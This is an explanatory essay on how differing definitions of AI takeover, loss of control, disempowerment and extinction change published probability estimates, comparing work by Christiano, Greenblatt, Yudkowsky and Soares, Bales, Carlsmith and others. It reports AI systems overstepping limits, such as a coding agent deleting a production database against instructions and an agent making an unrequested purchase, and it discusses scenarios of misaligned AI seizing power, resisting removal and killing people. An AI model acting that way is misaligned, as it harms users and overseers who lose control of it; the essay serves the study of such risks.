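# Definitions of AI takeover and how they change probability estimates

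## What does "AI takeover" mean, and what must a probability of it specify?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power over the world. Forecasters have published probabilities of an AI takeover ranging from below 1% to above 80%. Their estimates differ partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they use the term for different events.

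In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute worked with eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk. Nine of them were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the group's median probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%. But the group's median probability of AI having severe negative effects on humanity was 30%, which is 250 times higher.

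The same people gave both answers without contradicting themselves. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the exact wording. An "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The 30% estimate covered a much broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction through AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. Because both the outcomes and the deadline changed between the questions, the figures cannot show how much of the rise each change explains.

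The study also had a "concerned" group of eleven specialists referred by the funder's staff and the effective altruism community. They gave 20% on the catastrophe question and 40% on the looser one. Their estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' on the catastrophe question and a third higher on the looser one. Eleven people a side, picked because they disagreed, are a poor sample of expert opinion, but the results are good evidence that wording matters because each group answered both questions.

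The study's closest question to takeover was when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and hold at least as much power over humans as humans held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A typical concerned participant therefore expected AI to displace humans within about two decades, yet put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at only one in five. Those answers are also consistent, because displacement as worded requires no harm to anyone. It could happen if people gladly handed their decisions to trustworthy machines. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which AI futures are good or bad.

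### The basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers may build a system to pursue a goal, or goal-directed behaviour may emerge in training, and in either case nobody yet has a reliable way to make sure the goal is the right one. Misalignment does not require consciousness or hostility, since a system with a badly specified objective can do damage while behaving exactly as it was trained to.

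AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work humans can do, though the exact threshold varies between sources. Rosenberg and colleagues used the related term "powerful AI" for systems that exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics and the concerned group in their study agreed that such AI would probably arrive by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively.

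Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. It can be small and reversible or total and permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do at time t and what developers, governments and technical safeguards can do to monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula expresses a comparison but can't be used to calculate a number. It does help separate the claim that the gap is growing from the claim that it is already too wide, which people often confuse. Capability may grow faster than control while the safeguards are still more than adequate, and the gap may already be too wide even if it has stopped growing.

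Human disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to shape what happens to them or to civilisation, whether or not anyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that it could coexist with material prosperity. People who hand decisions to machines have only delegated power if they keep effective decision rights and can still replace the machines.

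Writers use "takeover" for different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats takeover as a requirement for fully automating production or research. Whether the takeover goes well or badly then depends on whether the AI's goals include long-run human flourishing. Under this definition, someone could assign a 90% probability to takeover and still expect a good outcome.

### Power over people and power to act

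Most arguments about takeover are meant to show that AI systems could gain vast power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) asks how people would be affected if they did. He considers only cases where AI systems actively seize power, not cases where human groups use AI to seize it or where the world grows too complex for people to steer. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and that their goals include no respect for human flourishing.

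Bales shows that whether one side's gain in power means the other's loss depends on which of two meanings of "power" is used. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Illegitimate power-over always has a loser, since domination requires someone to dominate, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer may grow rich and gain power-to, and the patients who recover gain it too.

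The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, the instrumental convergence thesis, concerns power-to. Money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals have reason to acquire them. But even if AI gains power-to, and power-over comes at someone's expense, it doesn't follow that humans lose power. An argument for disempowerment needs further steps, which depend on what people are supposed to lose. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss.

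Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. AI systems that controlled weapons and infrastructure, and forced people to work on their projects, would dominate those people. A basketball coach who sets the team's training with its consent and for its benefit has legitimate power over the players, and so does not disempower them. On one influential view, the unchecked ability to give orders is enough for domination, even if no one gives any. Bales thinks domination in this potential sense follows fairly readily from his starting assumptions, and he concentrates on whether AI systems would exercise such power.

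Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a decent life: to find food and shelter, form relationships and pursue something meaningful. AI systems would incapacitate humanity without commanding anyone if they took so much land, energy and material that too little remained for people to live on.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the direction of civilisation. Decisions made democratically or by a human dictator don't count, because AI systems aren't the ones deciding. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep Earth and flourish there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. He leaves open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for this, since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it is, but a forecaster who gives a probability of disempowerment has to decide whether to include it.

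AI power might lead to these losses through power-over, if AI systems control people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building rivals. One weakness Bales finds in this argument is that it needs AI capabilities to fall within what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where systems are strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance. Far more capable systems would have little use for our labour and face little threat from us. Capabilities may pass through that zone if they grow gradually, but any system able to subdue humanity might already be past it.

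The argument's other weak point is its assumption that force works better than trade. Countries often buy what they want from each other because war harms even the winner. An AI system that attacked people would invite retaliation from people who had AI systems of their own and were perhaps allied with the attacker's rivals. If AI systems traded instead, they could still disempower people through economic pressure or manipulation, but the argument for that outcome would be longer and less certain.

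The second route involves power-to and doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. AI systems might take resources that people depend on, or reshape the world in ways that suit people badly, without caring about humans at all. This risk depends almost entirely on the scope of their goals. A stock-trading system that aims only to give advice on one trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, can always use more. In the extreme case, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that an AI could use the atoms in human bodies for something else. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have such insatiable goals.

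He closes with ten claims that bear on whether radical disempowerment will happen. Four concern goals: some systems will be goal-driven, some of their goals will be broad in scope, people will lack the control needed to make those goals safe, and seeking power will help achieve them. Three concern the systems' position: they will far outperform humans at the relevant tasks, they will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily give them substantial power. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than cooperation, and that AI systems will gain power-to in ways that deprive others of theirs. Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of these claims are false, and might not happen even if all of them are true.

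Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if the strong claims hold. He considers the existing arguments for those claims speculative and the question unsettled, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He gives no probabilities, but his analysis matters to anyone who does, because "the probability of human disempowerment" could refer to either potential domination or mass incapacitation. Potential domination requires little beyond the assumption that AI becomes powerful, whereas mass incapacitation also requires AI to have extreme goals of a particular kind.

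### What an estimate has to state

A usable estimate has to answer seven questions.

- Who ends up with power? It could be AI systems acting on their own aims, or a small group of people whose AI systems obey them. The catastrophe question in the 2023 study required only that AI be the cause, so it could cover both.
- How much power do they hold? Control of one country, of most resources and of every important decision are different thresholds. In Bales's galaxy example humans keep a whole planet and still lose nearly everything else.
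- By what means do they get it? Candidates include force, deception, a voluntary handover, and lawful acquisition through work and trade. Some of these may look like ordinary economic life while they are happening.
- For how long? The million-year condition in the 2023 study is unusually precise. Sienicki and Sienicki require instead that the loss be permanent, with no realistic means of restoring human influence, which is closer to what most people fear but harder for anyone to verify.
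- With what harm? The possibilities run from none at all, through mass death, to extinction.
- Within what time window? An estimate should also make clear whether the deadline applies to the seizure of power or to the harm that follows it.
- On what assumptions? A probability "given AGI by 2035" or "if governments do nothing" is a conditional probability. It can be far higher than the same person's overall estimate.

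The choice of time window can greatly change a probability estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* models what happens after takeover with an extinction hazard m(t), the risk per unit of time at each moment t. The chance that humanity survives until time t is then M(t) = exp(−∫m(s)ds), with the integral running from the takeover to t. With a hypothetical constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of extinction is about 10% within ten years of takeover and about 63% within a hundred. Two people who agree completely about the danger could therefore publish different figures because they chose different time windows.

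### Three rules for comparing estimates

Once two estimates are clearly defined, elementary probability shows whether both can be right and how to convert one into the other. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

An event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Someone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 10% can therefore put takeover with human extinction at no more than 10%. This limit does not apply to "extinction caused by AI", which could happen without a takeover, since people might use an obedient AI system to make a weapon that kills everyone. Someone could consistently give 10% to takeover and 12% to extinction caused by AI.

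The chance of "A or B" lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a takeover by misaligned AI and 8% to a human group seizing power with AI. The chance of at least one is 18% if the two can't both happen, 17.2% if they are independent, and 10% if the human seizure happens only when a misaligned AI takeover also happens. To narrow that range, the forecaster has to say how much the two overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this problem in their thousand-year question by defining the bad outcomes so that no two could both occur, which means each participant's probabilities can be added.

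The probability of a chain of events is the product of each event's probability given the events before it: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). For example, if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the window, a 40% chance of seeking power if it arrives, and a 25% chance of succeeding if it seeks power, the probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%.

Each probability in the product has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose takeover has a 10% chance, and mass death has a 50% chance if there is a takeover but a 6% chance overall. The chance of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Multiplying by the overall 6% instead gives 0.6%, about an eighth of the correct figure.

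A chain also covers only one path to an outcome. One concerned participant in the 2023 study, under the pseudonym Yael, gave Rosenberg and colleagues enough figures to show this. Yael put 31.5% on the chance that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Yael's chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 30.5% if that happened and 19.4% if it didn't. The first path contributes 9.6 percentage points (31.5% × 30.5%) and the second 13.3 (68.5% × 19.4%), which add up to Yael's overall estimate of 22.9%. The first path alone gives less than half of that total. Similarly, multiplying the probabilities of Bales's ten claims would not give the probability of disempowerment, because he allows that it could happen even if some of the claims are false.

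These rules apply to one person's probabilities, but surveys usually publish medians. If the same people answer both questions consistently, the median for a narrower event still cannot exceed the median for a wider one. The rules for sums and products, however, may not hold for medians. For example, suppose one forecaster gives 0% to both A and B, a second gives 30% to A and 0% to B, and a third gives 0% to A and 30% to B. The medians for A and B are both 0%, but the median for "A or B" is 30%.

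## How much does the number change between takeover, mass death and extinction?

People often asked Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, how likely AI was to lead to a really bad outcome. In 2023 he answered with a list of probabilities, because he thought the question had many versions with different answers.

Christiano defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. He put the probability of this at 22%. Of that, 15 percentage points were for a takeover by AI systems that humans build. The other 7 were for cases where those systems don't take over but build even smarter AI, and a takeover follows later.

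He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. Of those 20 points, 11 came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. His highest figure was 46%, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. This was the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

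The three answers overlap, so the table divides them into outcomes that cannot happen together.

| Outcome | Probability | Counts as takeover | Counts as mass death | Counts as a damaged future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Takeover, but most humans survive those years | 11% | 11 | – | 11 |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% | – | 9 | 9 |
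| Neither, but the future is damaged in another way | 15% | – | – | 15 |
| None of these | 54% | – | – | – |
| Total | 100% | 22% | 20% | 46% |

Takeover and mass death have almost the same probability, but the probability that both happen is only 11 percentage points. Nearly half of the mass-death probability comes from outcomes without a takeover. Most people survive in 26 of the 46 percentage points assigned to a damaged future, which a listener who takes "doom" to mean death would not expect.

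Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance of mass death if there is a takeover. This is a minimum, because the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. Christiano thought almost all of the takeover probability fell within those ten years, but the deaths could come later. If there were a further 3% chance of a takeover that killed most people after the ten years, the figure would be 14% divided by 22%, or 64%.

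Christiano gave no separate figure for extinction. He used "most humans" to mean more than half. He labeled the 9 points for other mass deaths as extinction when he added up the 46%, but later explained that he had assumed extinction and the death of most humans were about equally likely in those cases and wasn't sure of it. His numbers imply only that the probability of takeover with extinction within the ten years is at most 11%.

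He also warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that the figures had "0.5 significant figures". At that precision, the gap between 22% and 20% is too small to be meaningful. The gap between 22% and 46% is also within his daily variation, but his estimate for a damaged future must be higher than his estimate for takeover on any given day, because the first category includes every takeover as he counted it.

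His estimates assumed that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. With no effort, he put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at about 50%, up from 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. He doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent situation, but dropping the assumption of realistic efforts changed his estimate much more than switching from takeover to mass death.

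One commenter who agreed with the substance of Christiano's view put takeover at 24% and doom at 31%, and set aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of the usual categories. Within the remaining 67%, the commenter gave a 10% chance to an existential catastrophe from misuse of AI, or about 7% overall. If that didn't happen, the commenter gave a 40% chance that AI would take over the world before anyone solved alignment, or 24% overall (67% × 90% × 40%). The 31% for doom is the sum of these two risks, which leaves 36% for things going fine.

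The 33% reserve makes the commenter's figures hard to compare with anyone else's. Excluding it and scaling the other categories up to total 100% raises the chance of takeover to 36% and of doom to 46%. The commenter also imagined many people living reasonable lives in about half of the takeover scenarios, and so put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%.

### From takeover to deaths

Christiano's 50% was a by-product of other estimates. Ryan Greenblatt addressed the question directly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he called low-effort and very speculative. He guessed that if misaligned AI takes over, the expected death toll is about half of the people then alive and the chance of extinction is about 25%.

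His definitions are narrow. A takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power while going egregiously against their developers' intentions and without any other human group controlling them. It doesn't count if they get that power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deals. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, unless humans made an informed choice to die out or become something else. "Death" includes changing a person into someone very different without their consent.

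Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people. AI systems might kill them to win or keep power, and failed attempts along the way might kill many more. AI systems might also build so much industry that it boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere, killing people as a side effect. Or they might actively want to kill or alter people, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training.

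Much of his estimate depends on the second cause. He accepts that if AI systems held all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. They would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources in space that they could eventually reach. Even a very slight motive could therefore be enough to keep people alive, though perhaps only in shelters while the oceans boil.

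An AI's motive to spare humanity could come from its own preferences or from someone else's. Greenblatt suggests that aliens the AI later meets might reward it for having spared humanity. He also considers "acausal trade" possible, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. These ideas are speculative even for this subject, and they account for more than half of his confidence that a motive would exist.

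He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that a slight motive fails to save people at 20%. The AI systems might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to them. Several of them might be racing for resources, so that none can spare what it would take to protect humans. Or they might never get around to it, as people and organisations often neglect easy things that they care about only a little. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

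Greenblatt adjusts this upwards a little because the AI systems might care about humans a lot or might not want to expand fast. He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He puts a 4% chance on extinction caused by a deliberate wish to kill or alter people. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

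The extinction figures come to about 23% if they don't overlap: 15% from industry, 4% from hostile motives, and 5% of the remaining 85% from the takeover itself. Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. He doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but it fits his other numbers. Leaving extinction aside, industry kills about 16% of people in his estimates and the takeover about 21%, which together make about 34% if the two are independent. The full calculation is then:

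25% × 100% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

This is an average over very different outcomes, so half of humanity isn't necessarily the most likely death toll. One commenter who replied to Greenblatt thinks outcomes near the middle are the least likely, because people would fight back if they saw the oceans start to boil, and an AI system would then either lose or have a reason to kill everyone. The commenter compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. They expect about 89% of people to die in a takeover.

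### Would AI systems care even slightly?

A reader who replied to Redwood Research accepted most of the reasoning but couldn't put the chance of AI caring "even a little bit" above 10–15%. The reader gave only about 1% to AI systems picking up a suitable preference in training, because making an AI value humans for their own sake, and keep doing so as it became far more intelligent, would take so much success at alignment that a takeover probably wouldn't have happened. Most of the remaining probability was for trade with aliens.

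If the chance that the systems have a motive to spare humans is 10–15% instead of 85%, and everyone dies without such a motive, then extinction is at least 85% likely after a takeover, unless the systems have no interest in expanding. Greenblatt and his reader could therefore agree on the probability of takeover and still differ by more than a factor of three on the probability of extinction through takeover.

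Other critics argued in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI system that cares slightly about humans may still give up nothing for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just buys peaches and doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of all reachable resources might still be an entire galaxy, and the AI system may care more about the galaxy than about humans. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he had meant something stronger, a willingness to give up a small share of one's resources however large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks humans care in this way, since few would kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that humans are a single example and AI systems may turn out very differently.

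I find the critics' point about wording persuasive, but it doesn't settle which kind of caring AI systems would have.

The argument from trade has a similar gap. A buyer who wants humanity preserved might be satisfied with frozen copies or a zoo, and another might pay more for something worse. Greenblatt later became a bit less optimistic, raising his estimate that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity from around 25% to around 35%. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves at about 35%, and the chance that trade would supply the motive at about 75%, provided that the systems care about such trades and nobody outbids the friendly buyers.

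Critics also questioned Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from the takeover itself. He had given moderate weight to the fact that human coups usually kill a small part of the population. But an AI system, unlike coup leaders, might not want people to rule over, and it might kill survivors to keep them from sabotaging it or building a rival. Greenblatt answered that mass killing early on would provoke a stronger response, while a system that had already built up its power slowly would gain little from it. He agrees that mass killing would be more likely if the AI systems were weaker or if many of them were competing.

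### The view that takeover means extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the opposite position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". They don't claim certainty, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might save them.

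Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system indifferent to people could use the energy in the biosphere, and that Earth would freeze if the system enclosed the Sun to collect its power. The system would also have a reason to remove humans, because a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. Sparing people would take few of its resources, but that doesn't help if the system doesn't care about them. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares letting that light through to the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't do for everyone who asks.

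Christiano disagreed in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought that billions of deaths after a takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including protecting creatures they mostly don't care about. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would have no such motives. He thought humanity would most likely die because of a war between powerful AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could decide the winner and any side that protected bystanders could lose. He considered complete indifference a possible but less likely cause.

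Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI system would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such a system to build an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to remove animal suffering. He doesn't count such an imitation as human survival. He thinks getting a system to care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, likewise describes caring about people in the right way as a narrow target.

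*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. Training on human writing might give AI systems enough concern for humanity that they would not let it die out when saving it would take almost none of their resources. Humans would then survive but permanently lose control of the future. Nobody can yet test which of these accounts is right, because they concern the values of systems far more capable than any researchers have studied.

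Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "death". An AI system might scan people's brains and keep the copies, which Soares considers plausible if aliens would buy them. Greenblatt counts people as dead if their copies are never run, but not if they would accept being uploaded on reflection. He says that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would make little difference to his numbers. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about what AI systems would want.

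For someone who gives takeover a 20% chance, Greenblatt's original figure implies a 5% chance of extinction through takeover, while Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies nearly 20%. A Lawfare review of their book calls its central thesis unproven, but the reviewer's doubts are about earlier steps: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. A reader can share those doubts and still think a takeover would kill everyone.

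Greenblatt and Christiano both say that the death toll makes little difference to their priorities, because losing control of the future is bad enough. A commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If so, forecasters who give the public only the probability of takeover leave out what people most want to know, which is how likely they are to be killed.

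### Control of resources and extinction in past cases

All of these estimates start from arguments about how AI systems would behave. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* instead starts from groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI in some way. Forecasters call such a group a reference class, and they often use its average as a first estimate before adjusting for the case at hand. He looks at what happened to other animals when more capable species appeared, and at earlier inventions, governments and companies, defective products, known extinction threats such as asteroids, and existing AI systems.

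His averages for extinction by 2070 run from about 0.03% to 4%, while those for AGI controlling resources that humans would otherwise have run from about 16% to 26%. Each range comes from averaging the same evidence in two ways. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, which a few high values can pull up. The geometric mean, which he calculates from the odds, gives very low values much more influence. The choice of mean changes his weighted averages a great deal.

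| Period | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Control, arithmetic | Control, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 1.0% | 0.007% | 14% | 0.8% |
| First 50 years | 3.8% | 0.03% | 16% | 26% |

Over fifty years, the estimated probability of control is about 4 times that of extinction using the arithmetic mean, and about 800 times using the geometric mean. Over ten years, the ratios are about 14 and 117, respectively. The estimate for control is always higher, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which mean is used.

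The extinction estimates also depend on what counts as a similar case. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, that suggests a rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so he also divides 50% by eight to get about 6%. Dividing by all 450 or so primate species gives about 0.1%.

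Freitas-Groff's figure for AI control is mostly a share of resources, not a probability. It combines government spending as a share of the economy, the proportion of work that AI could automate, and the chance that a major invention transforms society. A figure of 16% could mean a 16% chance that AI controls all resources, or that it will certainly control about a sixth of them, and only the first resembles a takeover. Freitas-Groff has said humans could keep their autonomy if they decide what the AI systems do with those resources. He places existential risk between his figures for extinction and control, because extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment and control includes outcomes that are good for humans.

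The spreadsheet results also show signs of error. The fifty-year average for AI's share of the economy is 30.5%, which is below the lowest estimate in that group, 34.3%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and asks readers not to treat it as final.

The estimates for control and extinction are nearly the same in the reference class he weights most heavily, the arrival of more intelligent species. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean is 6.7% for extinction and 6.0% for control of resources. The much higher overall figure for control comes from governments, companies, inventions and automation, where people usually remain in charge.

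## Does a partial loss of control count as takeover?

People can lose control of an AI system for an afternoon, or of a power grid for a month, and still run the world afterwards. Some writers call these events "loss of control" but also use the phrase for the permanent end of human rule. A probability of "loss of control" may therefore refer to something that has already happened or could happen only once.

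### From deviation to extinction

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues try to separate these cases. The team works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described an outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate its economic cost.

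They rank scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence depends on how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to end the harm already under way, but not on how long repairs take afterwards.

At the lowest level, a "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to stop. For example, an AI coding system deleted a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's web agent, Operator, made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion in losses. They based this on a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation.

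"Bounded loss of control" does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can contain it if they accept the consequences. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of the computers that run critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 scenarios are at this level.

"Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios all reach this level and end in human extinction. The team puts the cost of extinction at about $550 trillion.

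Stix and colleagues argue that small failures, which they call deviations, shouldn't count as loss of control. The least expensive of their 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so they infer that researchers don't use the term for such failures. This is reasonable evidence of how researchers use the term but weak evidence of where the threshold should be, because people who write about AI catastrophes have little reason to describe small ones. Stix and colleagues also say their boundaries aren't meant to be exact.

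The scale also can't represent an event that is permanent but causes little financial damage. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, which gives every scenario the same rating on both.

That gap matters because a permanent takeover might cause no economic loss, if AI systems took over every important decision but kept people rich and healthy. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is too uncertain. Their top level also includes events that aren't takeovers. They accept that a malfunction in a system with no misaligned aims could cause a loss of control. If such a malfunction killed everyone, it would be a strict loss of control even though no AI system ever held power.

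### Official definitions

Policymakers are working with several definitions that differ in how serious a loss of control must be to count. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes the deleted database, since the user couldn't reliably direct the system. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the EU market.

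A bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 defines loss of control even more loosely. The behaviour it lists includes acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the intended scope. The last item is unpredictable behaviour "so as to be harmful to humanity", and it isn't clear whether the quoted words limit the whole list or only that item. If only that item, a loss of control occurs whenever an AI system ignores an instruction.

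The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a much stricter definition. One or more AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which didn't make clear whether a disaster that people could reverse at enormous expense would count. The new wording includes such disasters, so it covers the worst bounded cases as well as the strict ones.

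Loss of control can also be active, where AI systems undermine human control, or passive, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts its discussion to active cases and mentions passive ones mainly in a footnote. A probability based on that discussion would therefore leave out most of gradual disempowerment, in which human influence shrinks as society comes to rely on AI.

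Bengio's team gives no probability for loss of control. It reports that expert opinion on likelihood "varies greatly": some experts take human extinction seriously, while others find such outcomes implausible. The sceptics argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The team attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Differing definitions may add to the disagreement, since one expert asked about "loss of control" may have a very expensive recovery in mind and another may have extinction in mind.

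A loss of control in this sense requires that AI systems are able to undermine human control, that they tend to use that ability, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity. The review concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level required, and that they posed no immediate risk of such a loss of control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

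Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives probabilities for both partial and total loss of control. He examines whether misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They are agentic planners, which make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning they plan using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

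The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. The table also gives the answers of superforecasters whom the forecasting company Good Judgment later asked about the same premises. Each running product is the probability that every premise up to that point is true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
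| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways with high impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
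| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The fourth premise describes a partial loss of control. A trillion dollars in damage is about 700 times the upper limit for a deviation, but people could still govern the world after losing that much. The damage needn't come from one event, because Carlsmith counts what all such systems do collectively. The fifth premise is the closest to AI takeover. It requires the loss of power to be permanent, but it doesn't require a single dominant system or any deaths.

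Carlsmith's probability of takeover is therefore about 14% if a trillion-dollar failure counts and about 5% if only the disempowerment of nearly everyone does. The difference, 8 percentage points before rounding, is the probability that misaligned AI systems do enormous damage but humanity keeps its power. His final 5% estimate excludes these outcomes, which make up most of the probability he gave to serious failures.

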